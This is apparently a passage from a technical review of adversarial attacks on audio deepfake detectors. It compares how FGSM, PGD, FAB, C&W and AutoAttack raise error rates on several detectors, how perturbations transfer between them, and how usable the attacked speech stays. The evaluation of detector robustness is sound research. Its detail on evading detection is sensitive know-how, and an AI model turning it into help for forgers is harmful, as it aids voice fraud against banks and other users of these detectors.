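PGDL2 did more damage than FGSM to every detector at every level, even though the L2 norm of its perturbations was about 21% smaller. Its lead grew with the level, from 14 to 27 percentage points on LCNN, from 1 to 12 on SpecRNet, and from 10 to 34 on RawNet3.

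This comparison changes both the number of steps and the norm. PGDL2 can put most of its perturbation where the detector is most sensitive, which FGSM cannot do, so it might have done more damage even with a single step. Running L-infinity PGD on the same detectors would separate the two effects. The paper does not report that result, although the code that Kawa and colleagues released supports the attack.

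Liu and colleagues kept the norm fixed, and PGD still outperformed FGSM by up to 45 points. The extra steps are therefore more likely than the norm to be the main reason for PGDL2's lead, although spectra and waveforms may differ in this respect.

### Why FGSM got weaker with a larger budget

Raising FGSM's budget from 0.0005 to 0.001 lowered LCNN's EER from 81% to 71% and SpecRNet's from 97% to 87%. The detectors were no safer at the larger budget, because an attacker could still use any perturbation allowed by the smaller one.

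*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists such a decline among the warning signs that a gradient-based attack is failing. The attack here is probably overshooting.

In Liu and colleagues' tests, however, FGSM became stronger with every increase in ε. Both results could belong to the same curve:

- With a very small ε, the perturbation barely moves the scores and the EER stays near its clean value.
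- With a somewhat larger ε, the gradient is still a good guide, so many recordings change sides and the EER can go far above 50%.
- With a very large ε, the gradient is a poor guide and the perturbation acts more like loud noise. Real and fake speech then get similar scores, and the EER drifts towards 50%.

Liu and colleagues' smallest budget would be at the start of this curve. Their largest appears to be at the far end, since it left all three detectors within two percentage points of 50%. Kawa and colleagues' budgets would all be past the peak for LCNN and SpecRNet.

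This is an inference, because neither study tested one detector across the full range of ε. Liu and colleagues tested no values between ε = 1 and ε = 5, and Kawa and colleagues tested none below 0.0005.

An attacker can easily prevent FGSM's success rate from falling as the budget grows. After computing the gradient once to get the FGSM direction, the attacker can try many step lengths in that direction and keep the shortest one that changes the decision.

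### Why FAB stayed at 63% on LCNN

Tripling FAB's overshoot η raised LCNN's EER by only 0.16 percentage points. With 5,000 recordings in each class, that is eight recordings per class.

Changing η did alter the perturbations. SpecRNet's EER rose from 21% at η = 10 to 30% at η = 30 when Kawa and colleagues tested it on FAB perturbations made for LCNN.

A possible explanation is that FAB failed on the same share of recordings each time. The Torchattacks version of FAB returns such recordings unchanged, along with any that the detector already gets wrong. Suppose that the detector's clean error rate is e and that FAB flips a share f of the correctly classified recordings in each class. If the threshold for the EER stays near 0, then

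EER = e + (1 − e) · f

For LCNN, e is 2.27%, so EERs of 63.05% and 63.21% give f = 62.2% and 62.4%. FAB would then have returned about 38% of the correctly classified recordings unchanged at every setting.

This would explain the flat EER, because a recording counts as one error once its score crosses the threshold, and pushing the score further with a larger η adds no further errors. The paper also averages distortion over successfully attacked recordings only, which suggests that some attacks failed.

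It is harder to explain why the share of failures would be the same for every η. FAB can't move a recording whose gradient is zero at any η, but zero gradients can't explain a failure rate of 38%. FGSM relies on the same gradient, and the same formula implies that it flipped about 81% of LCNN's correctly classified recordings at its smallest budget.

The library's limit on the size of FAB's perturbations is not a good explanation either. A larger η would push more perturbations over the limit, so the EER should fall. Also, the default limit is about 0.031, while the distortion values suggest an average change per sample of only about 0.001 at η = 30. Unchanged recordings can explain why a larger overshoot made no difference, but the 38% remains unexplained. Anyone with the code could check this by counting the recordings that FAB returns unchanged at each setting.

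FAB's weak results on LCNN and SpecRNet are probably due largely to the settings. Kawa and colleagues used a far larger overshoot than Croce and Hein, and they don't report raising the library's default of a single run of ten iterations. The results are therefore little evidence of how FAB would do on these detectors with its intended settings.

### Is RawNet3 really the most robust?

Kawa and colleagues call RawNet3 the most robust of their three detectors. Its EER averages 48.6% over the nine attack settings, compared with 78.7% for LCNN and 88.0% for SpecRNet. Its worst EER is 85.5%, compared with 97.9% for LCNN and 99.1% for SpecRNet.

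The average matters little here, because an attacker who has the model can run all nine attacks and use the best one. A detector with an EER of 85.5% offers no protection. The ranking of detectors also depends on the attack, since RawNet3 has the lowest EERs under FGSM and PGDL2 but the highest under FAB at every level.

RawNet3 may be hard to fool, and FAB may have succeeded only because it used larger perturbations than the other attacks. Alternatively, FGSM and PGDL2 may have missed weaknesses because of misleading gradients, too few steps or badly chosen perturbation budgets.

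#### Misleading gradients

*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) attributes gradient masking to gradients that are missing or incorrect, depend on randomness when the network runs, or are too small or too large to use.

Gradients that round to zero are a poor explanation for the RawNet3 results. If most recordings had such gradients, PGDL2 would have been stuck too, but the EER under PGDL2 rose from 31% to 55% as the budget grew. The explanation could still hold only if PGDL2 started from random points, where the gradient could differ from the one at the original recording. The paper does not specify PGDL2's starting points.

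*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) suggests that a large gap between a reasonable single-step attack and stronger attacks is a sign that the gradient at the original input points in an unhelpful direction. In its tests on image networks, accuracy under FGSM predicted accuracy under the much stronger AutoAttack suite well, except on the networks with masked gradients. On RawNet3, the EER under FAB is 53 points higher than under FGSM at the lowest level and 64 points higher at the highest. But on SpecRNet, the EER under the strongest attack is only 1 point higher than under FGSM at the lowest level.

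*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* treats it as suspicious when single-step attacks beat iterated ones or when attacks without access to the model beat those with access. RawNet3 shows neither of these other warning signs. PGDL2 beat FGSM, and FGSM did more damage with RawNet3's own gradients (21%) than with perturbations computed on the other two detectors (at most 11%). RawNet3's gradient therefore does contain useful information, though perhaps only for very small changes.

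#### Too few steps

PGDL2 raised RawNet3's EER to 55% at the largest budget tested. The EER was still rising at that point, so a larger budget would probably raise it further. An attack that works properly should be able to fool any detector every time if the perturbation is unlimited, but nobody has reported how large a budget PGDL2 needs to do this on RawNet3.

Ten steps may also be too few. In *Can DeepFake Speech be Reliably Detected?*, white-box attacks on other detectors reached their highest success rates after about 50 iterations. Extra steps add more time on RawNet3, which takes about seven times as long as SpecRNet to process a recording. They would not help much if each step were so large that the attack kept overshooting the region where it could succeed.

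#### Unequal perturbations

Kawa and colleagues' transfer results suggest that FAB's advantage over the other attacks on RawNet3 did not come simply from adding more noise.

Perturbations computed on RawNet3 raised LCNN's EER from 2.27% to 6.80% with FGSM at ε = 0.0005, but only to 2.28% with FAB at all three values of η. FAB's first step in the L-infinity norm goes in the same direction as FGSM's, so perturbations of similar size should have raised the EER by similar amounts. FAB therefore probably changed the recordings by much less than 0.0005 per sample.

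On LCNN, by contrast, the two attacks seem to have used perturbations of similar size, because they did about equal damage when Kawa and colleagues tried them on SpecRNet.

FAB may instead have failed in that test and returned every recording unchanged, which would also explain the 2.28%. That seems less likely, because the same kind of perturbation had a tiny effect on a version of LCNN that Kawa and colleagues had retrained on attacked speech. That detector's EER was 8.82% on clean recordings and rose from 9.01% to 9.04% as η increased.

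If FAB's perturbations really were that small, RawNet3 is less robust than LCNN when robustness is measured by the smallest change that flips a decision, which is what FAB searches for. FGSM and PGDL2 would then have failed because even their smallest budgets were too large for RawNet3.

For example, suppose we estimate from RawNet3's gradient that changing each sample by 0.00001 would reach the decision boundary. FAB's first step would then change each sample by about 0.0001 with η = 10 and about 0.0003 with η = 30. FGSM at ε = 0.0005 would change each sample by 50 times the estimate. The gradient direction may be nearly useless that far from the original audio, so doubling ε would make little difference. FGSM's EERs in the table are indeed close, at 21.18%, 20.95% and 21.12%.

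This seems the most likely explanation for the reversal, but the evidence for it is a few indirect results from single copies of the detectors. Kawa and colleagues chose their settings based on what listeners could hear and used the same ones for all three detectors, so they would not have learned from this procedure that RawNet3 needed smaller steps.

If many of FAB's perturbations on RawNet3 are smaller than the rounding steps of a 16-bit file, about 0.00003, saving the recording would destroy much of them. A forger who has to submit a file might then do no better with FAB than with PGD.

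### An experiment that could settle it

The simplest way to test whether the original budgets were too large is to run FGSM on RawNet3 at much smaller ones, such as 0.00001, 0.00003 and 0.0001. The original budgets were too large if the EER rises well above 21%, but not if it only falls towards the clean rate of 1.8%.

A fuller test would start by running FAB on all three detectors, with an overshoot of 1.05, 100 iterations and the final search, and measuring the size of the smallest successful perturbation for each recording. These sizes give the share of recordings that FAB can flip within any L-infinity limit. L-infinity PGD would follow at several of these limits, with 10, 50 and 200 steps and a range of step sizes. Square Attack, which needs no gradients, could then reveal weaknesses that the other attacks missed.

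| Explanation for RawNet3's results | What the experiment would find |
|---|---|
| It is hard to fool | All attacks need larger perturbations on RawNet3 than on LCNN and SpecRNet |
| Its gradients are misleading | Square Attack flips many recordings that PGD and FAB can't flip within the same limit |
| PGD had too few steps | PGD's success keeps rising well beyond ten steps |
| FAB used larger perturbations | FAB loses its lead when both attacks have the same limit |
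| The budgets were too large | FGSM and short-step PGD do more damage at smaller budgets |

More than one of these could be true. For instance, PGD may have had both too few steps and too large a budget, so the experiment should vary the two separately.

The results should also list fake and real speech separately, as Schäfer and Ludwig later did for FGSM and PGDL2. For FAB on RawNet3, this would show how much of the 85% would help a forger.

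## Do other and newer detectors resist better?

Newer detectors are not reliably harder to fool. In every 2025 or 2026 study with usable figures, at least one iterated attack fooled each white-box target on most recordings. This holds for detectors that take the raw waveform and for one that uses a large pretrained speech model as its front end. Some detectors needed more steps or a stronger attack than others, but the percentages can't be used to rank them because the studies differ too much in attack budgets, recordings and measures.

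### The first three detectors and a pretrained one

Schäfer and Ludwig came closest to repeating the comparison by Kawa and colleagues. They trained and attacked the same three detectors (LCNN, SpecRNet and RawNet3) and a fourth that combines wav2vec 2.0 with AASIST. White-box FGSM and PGDL2 attacks reduced the performance of all four, especially LCNN and SpecRNet.

Kawa and colleagues' versions of those two detectors use LFCC features, while RawNet3 and wav2vec 2.0 take the waveform. Hand-designed spectral features may therefore make a detector easier to attack. Size may also explain the difference, since RawNet3 and wav2vec 2.0 are much larger than the other two.

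Schäfer and Ludwig used the Malafide filter as their third attack instead of FAB, which had raised RawNet3's EER to 85% in the earlier study. Their result therefore confirms that RawNet3 resists FGSM and PGDL2 better than LCNN and SpecRNet do, but not that it is more robust in general.

### Raw waveforms against spectrograms

*Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection* compares the most detectors, six that take the waveform and six that take a spectrogram. Three of the spectrogram detectors (FFD, CORE and F3Net) were designed to find manipulated faces in images. The researchers trained all twelve on ASVspoof 2019, ASVspoof 2021 and CodecFake, and tested them on those collections plus ASVspoof 5 and WaveFake.

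Besides FGSM and PGD, they used DeepFool, from which FAB was developed, and the Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W). C&W has no fixed budget. It minimises the size of the perturbation plus a penalty that remains until the detector is wrong by a chosen margin. These are the average EERs in per cent on the 2019 logical access set:

| Attack | Six raw-waveform detectors | Six spectrogram detectors |
|---|---|---|
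| None | 10 | 5 |
| FGSM | 40 | 65 |
| PGD | 80 | 55 |
| C&W | 20 | 47 |
| DeepFool | 16 | 57 |

PGD again raised the EER of the raw-waveform detectors far more than FGSM did. The detector that looked most robust under FGSM, with an EER of 20%, reached 85% under PGD. The lowest EER among the six under PGD was 60%.

C&W and DeepFool barely raised the EER of the raw-waveform detectors, but what this means depends on which recordings the researchers attacked. If they attacked only the fakes, most of the fakes could have passed at the original threshold while the EER stayed low, because both attacks tend to stop soon after the decision changes. If they also attacked real speech, the attacks must have failed on most recordings, because successful attacks would have pushed the EER far above 50%.

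There are good reasons not to believe the ranking in the spectrogram column, where PGD does less damage than either FGSM or DeepFool.

- On ASVspoof 5, each spectrogram detector has exactly the same result under all four attacks.
- The EERs for one detector, CQTNet, match the average of the other five to within one percentage point in 19 of 20 cases. Independent measurements would hardly do that.
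- Many of the EERs are incompatible with the AUC values printed beside them.

The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen real recording scores higher than a randomly chosen fake. If the EER is e, then at the threshold where the two error rates are equal, the detector accepts a share 1 − e of the real recordings and rejects the same share of the fakes. Every accepted real recording scores higher than every rejected fake, so the AUC is at least (1 − e)². Every rejected real recording scores lower than every accepted fake, so the AUC is at most 1 − e².

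An EER of 24% therefore requires an AUC of at least 57.8%, but the benchmark reports an AUC of 52% with that EER for the spectrogram detector ABCCapsNet under FGSM. Averaging over several budgets can't explain the mismatch, because averages obey the same limits. Eight of the twelve spectrogram results for FGSM and PGD on the 2019 set break these limits, while none of the 60 raw-waveform results for the two attacks across all five datasets do.

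#### Did the attack reach the waveform?

The benchmark's formulas add the perturbation to the audio, but the paper doesn't describe either of the two ways to do this for a spectrogram detector. The attacker can backpropagate the gradient through the front end to the audio, as in Kawa and colleagues' networks, or perturb the spectrogram and convert it back into sound.

The benchmark's distortion figures don't settle the question. For a raw-waveform detector attacked by FGSM at ε = 0.001, the mean squared change per sample can't exceed 0.001², or 0.000001. The benchmark reports 0.0095 on the 2019 set, 9,500 times as much. The researchers may have scaled the audio differently or measured the distortion on something other than the waveform, possibly spectrograms, since they also report a similarity index made for images.

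The budgets range up to 0.06 for PGD and 0.2 for FGSM. If these apply to samples between −1 and 1, the largest FGSM perturbation would be louder than most speech. The benchmark doesn't specify which budget or average over budgets its main results use. Its raw-waveform half is good evidence that PGD can defeat all six detectors, but not that it can do so with quiet perturbations.

### AASIST and other raw-waveform detectors

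Kayhan and Yan describe their white-box attacks more clearly. They attacked published copies of three detectors trained on the 2019 logical access set: AASIST; RawGAT-ST, which also uses graph attention; and Res-TSSDNet, a residual network that works directly on the audio samples. They altered 600 fakes that the detectors had classified correctly and left 600 real recordings unchanged.

The PGD budgets were 0.005 in the L-infinity norm and 1.0 in the L2 norm. Both are five times the largest budgets in Kawa and colleagues' tests, so the perturbations can be 14 decibels louder. C&W ran for 200 steps without a budget. All values except the step counts are in per cent:

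| Detector | Attack | Steps | Success rate | EER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | PGD, L-infinity | 20 | 94.0 | 61.92 |
| AASIST | PGDL2 | 10 | 94.5 | 49.42 |
| AASIST | C&W | 200 | 95.0 | 46.50 |
| RawGAT-ST | PGD, L-infinity | 100 | 73.2 | 21.04 |
| RawGAT-ST | PGDL2 | 50 | 91.2 | 26.47 |
| RawGAT-ST | C&W | 200 | 97.9 | 20.70 |
| Res-TSSDNet | PGD, L-infinity | 20 | 82.5 | 57.49 |
| Res-TSSDNet | PGDL2 | 10 | 97.8 | 50.08 |
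| Res-TSSDNet | C&W | 200 | 100.0 | 38.47 |

Without an attack, the EERs were between 1.17% and 2.17%. On AASIST, the gap between the best and worst attacks was only six of the 600 fakes, so the data show no real difference between the three attacks.

Kayhan and Yan tuned the number of PGD steps for each detector to reach similar success rates, so the table can't be used to rank the detectors. But RawGAT-ST withstood L-infinity PGD on 27% of the fakes even though the attack took five times as many steps as on AASIST. Fooling RawGAT-ST may require larger perturbations for some recordings, or PGD may have followed a misleading gradient. C&W's 97.9% success rate doesn't show which explanation is right, because C&W could use a perturbation of any size.

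RawNet2, an older raw-waveform detector, did no better. In *Pitch Imperfect*, Warren, Olszewski and colleagues (2025) attacked it on 2,800 recordings from the ASVspoof 2021 evaluation set. Their attack starts from the original recording and takes L-infinity steps towards the wrong class, so for a two-class detector it is PGD without a random start. At a budget of 0.005, RawNet2's accuracy fell to 0.7%.

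About 96% of the evaluation recordings are fake, so a program that called everything fake would score slightly higher than the 95% accuracy that Warren and colleagues measured before the attack. RawNet2's clean EER was 22%. The 0.7% accuracy under attack is easier to interpret, because it means almost every decision was wrong.

The attack needed an average of three steps at a budget of 0.005 and 22 at a budget of 0.001. Each step changed a sample by 0.001, so at the larger budget a typical successful perturbation changed no sample by more than about 0.003. At the smaller budget, the step was as large as the budget, so a sample could only stay at its original value or move to one edge of the allowed range. The attack might have succeeded sooner with smaller steps.

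#### One perturbation for every recording

The attacks so far compute a new perturbation for each recording. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Deepfake Audio Detectors and Vocoder Fingerprint Detectors* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, tests AASIST against an attacker with a harder task, who must learn a single perturbation from synthetic speech and add it unchanged to new fakes. All the speech comes from software trained on recordings of one woman reading aloud.

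When the perturbation was added to the waveform, FGSM fooled AASIST on none of the fakes, the Basic Iterative Method fooled it on all of them, and C&W had a consistently high success rate. PGD did only moderately well, which is surprising because it differs from the Basic Iterative Method only in its starting point, and both took 5,000 steps. The setup lists two waveform budgets, 0.003 and 0.006. The Basic Iterative Method left the audio in poor condition, so it may have used the larger one.

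Changing the spectrum was less effective than changing the waveform. PGD on the spectral magnitudes, followed by reconstruction with the original phase, succeeded on 26% to 53% of the fakes, depending on the speech generator. The other three attacks had little effect. These results fit the expectation that reconstruction weakens a spectral attack, but the waveform and spectral budgets are in different units, and a larger spectral budget might have closed the gap.

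*BIM-Based Adversarial Attacks Against Speech Deepfake Detectors* (2025) applies the Basic Iterative Method to waveforms and spectrograms to attack four detectors with different designs. It concludes that minimal, imperceptible perturbations can fool state-of-the-art detectors.

### What the EER hides

Schäfer and Ludwig object to earlier studies' reliance on the EER because it gives a single number for both accepted fakes and rejected real speech, so it doesn't show which class the detector gets wrong.

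Two detectors can have the same EER after an attack but make different errors at their usual thresholds. Suppose one accepts 60% of fakes and rejects 5% of real recordings, while another accepts 5% of fakes and rejects 60% of real recordings. Their EERs are identical if the second detector's scores mirror the first's with the classes exchanged. A bank would let forgers in if it used the first detector, but lock customers out if it used the second.

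The Malafide filter made LCNN and SpecRNet accept fakes, but made RawNet3 and the wav2vec 2.0 detector raise false alarms. Degrading the audio more made the false alarms worse, especially for the wav2vec 2.0 detector. Only the errors by LCNN and SpecRNet would help a forger, but a rise in EER on all four detectors would not distinguish those errors from false alarms.

In Kayhan and Yan's results, the EER can be a poor measure of how many fakes an attack gets past a detector. C&W got 97.9% of fakes past RawGAT-ST at the original threshold, yet the EER was 20.7%. On both AASIST and Res-TSSDNet, ranking the attacks by EER reverses their ranking by success rate. C&W has the highest success rate and the lowest EER on each.

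This is probably because PGD keeps raising a fake's score until its steps run out, while C&W's objective gives no further benefit for a higher score once the fake reaches the margin. Many C&W fakes then score above the threshold but below most real speech. Against a fixed threshold on AASIST, C&W worked at least as well as the other attacks, although it ranks as the weakest by EER.

### A detector with a pretrained front end

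*MixedTruth* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed white-box figures for a detector with a pretrained front end. The target is Nes2Net-X, which uses the 24-layer speech model XLS-R and has 318 million parameters. The paper compares it with its own detector, TruMix, which has 99 million parameters.

TruMix assigns each recording to one of eight classes, according to whether it contains speech, background sound or both, and whether each part is real or synthetic. The attacker starts with a recording that has at least one synthetic part and tries to make TruMix assign it to the class for the same parts, all real. Nes2Net-X has only two classes, so the attacker only needs to make it classify the recording as real.

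Zheng and colleagues ran 4,000 attacks for each row of this table. PGD took 20 steps, and all budgets are in the L-infinity norm. The results are in per cent:

| Attack | Budget | TruMix: target class reached | TruMix: valid evasion | Nes2Net-X: called real | Nes2Net-X: valid evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.0005 | 75.48 | 22.88 | 50.10 | 20.63 |
| PGD | 0.001 | 90.30 | 26.75 | 59.08 | 20.88 |
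| PGD | 0.002 | 95.38 | 26.63 | 61.73 | 19.31 |
| PGD | 0.004 | 97.08 | 22.31 | 60.58 | 15.00 |
| AutoAttack | 0.002 | 99.18 | 26.44 | 87.03 | 19.44 |

Testing with PGD alone makes Nes2Net-X look more robust than it is. Its error rate under PGD levels off at about 60% and falls slightly when the budget doubles from 0.002 to 0.004. This is a fault of the attack, as was FGSM's decline on LCNN and SpecRNet. At a budget of 0.002, the error rate was 62% under PGD but 87% under AutoAttack, the suite of four attacks that includes FAB, so PGD had missed successful attacks on about 1,000 of the 4,000 recordings.

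The table still can't show how much of the 87% the attack caused. In a separate test on 1,000 unaltered recordings, Nes2Net-X misclassified 30.3%, compared with 4.7% for TruMix. A quarter of the recordings attacked here combine real speech with a synthetic background. Nes2Net-X was built to detect synthetic speech, so it may classify many of these as real even without an attack. If the 4,000 recordings include ones that it misclassifies without an attack, the effect of PGD at the smallest budget is much less than 50 percentage points.

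TruMix was much more accurate on the unaltered recordings, but PGD fooled it more often at every budget. The attack on TruMix was also harder, because it had to produce one particular wrong class, and any of the other six would have counted as a failure.

#### FAB's part in AutoAttack

Among these newer studies, only the AutoAttack results involve FAB. Zheng and colleagues report a single success rate for the whole suite, so we can't tell how many, if any, of the additional successes on Nes2Net-X came from FAB.

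They also don't describe how they adapted the suite. One of its two Auto-PGD attacks uses a loss that doesn't work with two outputs, so they must have changed or omitted it for Nes2Net-X. The standard version also accepts any wrong class, whereas the attack on TruMix had to reach a chosen one. Kawa and colleagues' experiments therefore appear to be the only ones that measure FAB by itself on spoofed speech detectors.

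### Does the attacked recording remain usable?

A perturbation that fools the detector is of little use to a forger if it ruins the speech. Zheng and colleagues therefore count an attack as a valid evasion only if it meets four conditions:

- The detector assigns the recording to the target class.
- A speech recogniser, wav2vec 2.0, gets more than 80% of the content right. The measure is one minus the word error rate, with a minimum of zero.
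- A speaker recognition model gives the original and attacked voices a similarity above 80%.
- The signal-to-noise ratio is at least 20 decibels.

This is stricter than a limit on the perturbation's norm, and far fewer attacks succeed under it. At a budget of 0.002, PGD reached the target class on TruMix in 95% of cases but produced a valid evasion in only 27%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that changing the detector's decision is much easier than changing it while preserving the content, the voice and the signal quality.

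Their averages suggest that the low content scores are mainly due to something other than the perturbation. In the PGD attacks on TruMix, speaker similarity was above 98% at every budget and the signal-to-noise ratio was between 29 and 45 decibels, so most failures must come from the content condition. But the average content score was only 61% at the smallest budget, where the noise was 45 decibels below the signal, and an eightfold increase in the budget lowered it only to 55%. If the perturbation were the main cause, the score should have started higher and fallen faster.

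The recogniser probably made many mistakes on these recordings before the attack, perhaps because of their background sounds. The content score compares the recogniser's output with the correct transcript, not with its output for the unattacked recording, so those earlier mistakes are counted as effects of the attack. Another of the paper's tests suggests a further problem: attacked recordings with both synthetic speech and a synthetic background averaged a content score of exactly 0 at 35 decibels, while much noisier recordings of the same kind, at about 7 decibels, scored 18%.

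The valid evasion rate is therefore more likely a lower limit on what a forger could achieve than a good estimate of it. Measuring how much the attack increases word errors would be fairer. The preprint on universal perturbations does this, and its spectral PGD attack raised the average word error rate only from 3.96% to 5.24%.

### A detector without a gradient

Warren and colleagues propose a detector that can't be attacked using gradients. It uses six measurements of the voice: the mean and variation of its pitch, small cycle-to-cycle irregularities in pitch and loudness, and the mean and variation of the balance between tone and noise. A network then classifies the speech based on how these values change over time.

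The pitch-finding software searches for the best path through a set of candidates, and this search has no gradient. Warren and colleagues therefore conclude that no gradient-based attacker can succeed against the detector. They also report that the perturbations they computed for RawNet2 hardly affected the detector's accuracy.

Neither result rules out fooling the detector with small changes to the sound. Unlike FGSM, PGD and FAB, some attacks don't need a gradient. Square Attack needs only the detector's scores, and HopSkipJump, which Zheng and colleagues used on TruMix, needs only its decisions. An attacker could also replace the pitch search with a smooth approximation and compute gradients through that. Warren and colleagues don't report testing any of these attacks.

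The detector may be robust, since faint noise should not change the measured pitch much. Its clean EER of 24.7% is a more immediate problem, because at the EER threshold it accepts about one fake in four even without adversarial noise.

### Which results can be compared

The same percentage means different things in these studies, because they vary both how far the attacker may go and what counts as an error:

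| Study | Largest budget | Recordings attacked | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kawa and colleagues | 0.001 (L-infinity), 0.2 (L2) | real and fake | EER |
| Kayhan and Yan | 0.005 (L-infinity), 1.0 (L2) | fakes that the detector caught | success rate and EER |
| Warren and colleagues | 0.005 (L-infinity) | sample of an evaluation set that is 96% fake | accuracy |
| Zheng and colleagues | 0.004 (L-infinity) | mixtures and speech with a synthetic part | target class reached, valid evasion |

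The PGDL2 results don't show whether RawNet3 is more robust than AASIST. PGDL2 had a success rate of 94.5% on AASIST, while RawNet3's EER under PGDL2 was at most 55%. But the attacker on AASIST had five times the L2 budget, the training and test data were different, and a success rate can't be converted into an EER without the individual scores.

AASIST and Nes2Net-X can't be compared fairly either, for similar reasons. L-infinity PGD reached 94.0% against AASIST and 61.7% against the pretrained Nes2Net-X. Nes2Net-X therefore seems stronger, but the attack on it used less than half the budget, and its recordings included background sound. AutoAttack reached 87% against Nes2Net-X at that smaller budget, so much of the apparent difference could come from the choice of attack.

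Comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons across studies, if the attack budget and recordings stay the same. They support the claims that PGD is more effective than FGSM against raw-waveform detectors and that LCNN and SpecRNet are more vulnerable to FGSM and PGDL2. They don't separate the effect of a pretrained front end from those of model size and training data. That would require testing the same classifier with and without the pretrained model, trained on the same speech and attacked at the same budgets.

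## Does a perturbation computed on one detector fool another?

A perturbation computed on one detector sometimes fools another, but much less reliably than it fools the original. When Kawa and colleagues tested perturbations computed on one of their three detectors against the other two, the highest EER was 48.7%, compared with 99.1% for a white-box attack. At the other extreme, FAB perturbations that fooled RawNet3 had almost no effect on LCNN or SpecRNet.

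### Why perturbations transfer

Two detectors trained for the same task may respond to some of the same features of the sound, so their gradients can point in partly the same direction. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, analyse this with a straight-line approximation of the target's loss. Suppose that an attacker takes an L2 step of length ε along the gradient of their own detector. If g is the target's gradient and φ the angle between the two gradients, the target's loss rises by about

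ε · ‖g‖₂ · cos φ

The attack therefore transfers well if the target is sensitive to small changes (a large ‖g‖₂) and the two gradients are closely aligned (cos φ close to 1).

For example, detector A is the linear detector with weights (3, −4), which gives the recording (0.6, 0.2) a score of 1. Detector B has weights (4, −3) and detector C has weights (4, 3). All three have a threshold of 0, and the attacker has only A:

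| Perturbation computed on A | Score on A | Score on B | Score on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.8 | 3 |
| Smallest L2 change that reaches A's boundary: (−0.12, 0.16) | 0 | 0.84 | 3 |
| Twice that change: (−0.24, 0.32) | −1 | −0.12 | 3 |

B's gradient points in nearly the same direction as A's (cos φ = 0.96), but a perturbation just large enough to reach A's boundary falls well short of B's. Doubling the perturbation fools both detectors. C's gradient is perpendicular to A's, so no perturbation along A's gradient changes C's score.

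Even very weak alignment can matter when the input has many audio samples. Suppose two linear detectors each have 64,000 weights of equal size, and 51% of the weights have the same sign in both. An FGSM perturbation computed on one detector then moves the other's score 2% as much as it moves the first's. That is still about five times the typical effect of random noise with the same amplitude.

Another factor, according to Demontis and colleagues, is how much the loss of the attacker's detector depends on the particular data used to train it. If the loss is very irregular, the attack may reach a local maximum that exists only in that one trained copy.

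A perturbation that only just crosses its own detector's decision boundary should therefore transfer poorly. *Can DeepFake Speech be Reliably Detected?* provides some support for this. Its versions of PGD and iterative FGSM stop as soon as the attacked detector classifies a fake as real. On ASVspoof 2019 recordings, their perturbations transferred much less well between AASIST, RawNet2 and two similar detectors than those of an attack that uses only the detector's scores. The paper attributes the difference partly to the score-based attack's larger perturbations. In *D-CAPTCHA++* (2024), which also tests transfer between audio deepfake detectors, most of the examples that transferred had high confidence.

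### Transfer between LCNN, SpecRNet and RawNet3

Kawa and colleagues used the same three levels per attack as in their white-box tests. These are the EERs in per cent, from the lowest level to the highest:

| Computed on | Tested on | No attack | FGSM | PGDL2 | FAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCNN | SpecRNet | 2.58 | 25.42, 28.35, 29.93 | 35.26, 44.29, 48.67 | 21.29, 27.78, 30.25 |
| SpecRNet | LCNN | 2.27 | 25.00, 25.60, 25.30 | 16.25, 23.75, 29.08 | 5.91, 12.07, 17.10 |
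| LCNN | RawNet3 | 1.80 | 7.95, 9.48, 10.82 | 3.68, 8.13, 11.24 | 10.10, 11.49, 12.70 |
| SpecRNet | RawNet3 | 1.80 | 7.50, 9.01, 10.03 | 2.94, 5.49, 8.39 | 2.57, 4.08, 5.25 |
| RawNet3 | LCNN | 2.27 | 6.80, 9.84, 13.52 | 3.22, 4.44, 6.30 | 2.28, 2.28, 2.28 |
| RawNet3 | SpecRNet | 2.58 | 10.39, 16.83, 20.61 | 7.46, 12.67, 19.16 | 2.49, 2.49, 2.49 |

With an EER of 48.67%, SpecRNet does little better than guessing. The smaller increases also matter, because an EER of 10% is more than five times RawNet3's EER on unattacked audio.

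Some of the increase in EER may not come from transfer. Any added noise can cause a detector to make errors, and the paper reports no test with random noise of the same size. SpecRNet would be the most likely to be affected by such noise, because its EER rises more than LCNN's when the perturbations come from RawNet3. A noise test would show how much of each increase depends on the direction of the perturbation.

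### FGSM catches up with PGDL2

PGDL2 did more damage than FGSM in all nine white-box comparisons, but FGSM did more damage in 13 of the 18 transfer comparisons. The average transfer EERs were almost equal for FGSM (16.2%) and PGDL2 (16.1%), and lower for FAB (9.7%).

FGSM's perturbations had a larger L2 norm at every level, which gave it an advantage. PGDL2's later steps may also have exploited details of the detector it attacked that the others do not share. In Koerich and colleagues' music experiment, the iterated attack was also stronger than FGSM on the network it attacked but weaker on a different one.

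However, extra steps do not always make an attack too specific to the detector it was computed on. PGDL2 perturbations transferred from LCNN to SpecRNet far better than FGSM perturbations did. Liu and colleagues gave FGSM and PGD the same L-infinity budget on spectra and found that PGD transferred better in a large share of cases.

FGSM's transfer results also fit the idea that it overshoots on LCNN, the detector its perturbations were computed on. Raising the budget made these perturbations less effective on LCNN but more effective on SpecRNet. This could happen if the larger step overshoots LCNN's curved boundary but not SpecRNet's.

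### Why FAB transfers from LCNN but not from RawNet3

FAB's average was low, but its results varied widely between pairs of detectors. FAB perturbations computed on LCNN raised SpecRNet's EER to 30.25%, slightly more than FGSM did, and FAB was the most effective of the three attacks from LCNN to RawNet3 at every level. FAB perturbations computed on RawNet3 left LCNN's EER at 2.28%, almost exactly its EER without an attack.

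The FAB perturbations computed on RawNet3 were probably too small to fool the other detector. The overshoot η only multiplies the distance to the attacked detector's boundary, and RawNet3's boundary seems to be very close to the inputs. A large η therefore does not guarantee good transfer, because the other detector responds to the actual size of the change.

The results with RawNet3 as the target support this. At the highest level, FGSM perturbations from LCNN and SpecRNet were about equally effective, with EERs of 10.8% and 10.0%. FGSM fixes the perturbation size, so the two detectors seem to be about equally good sources. With FAB, the EERs were 12.7% and 5.3%, as expected if SpecRNet's boundary were closer than LCNN's and FAB therefore made smaller perturbations on SpecRNet.

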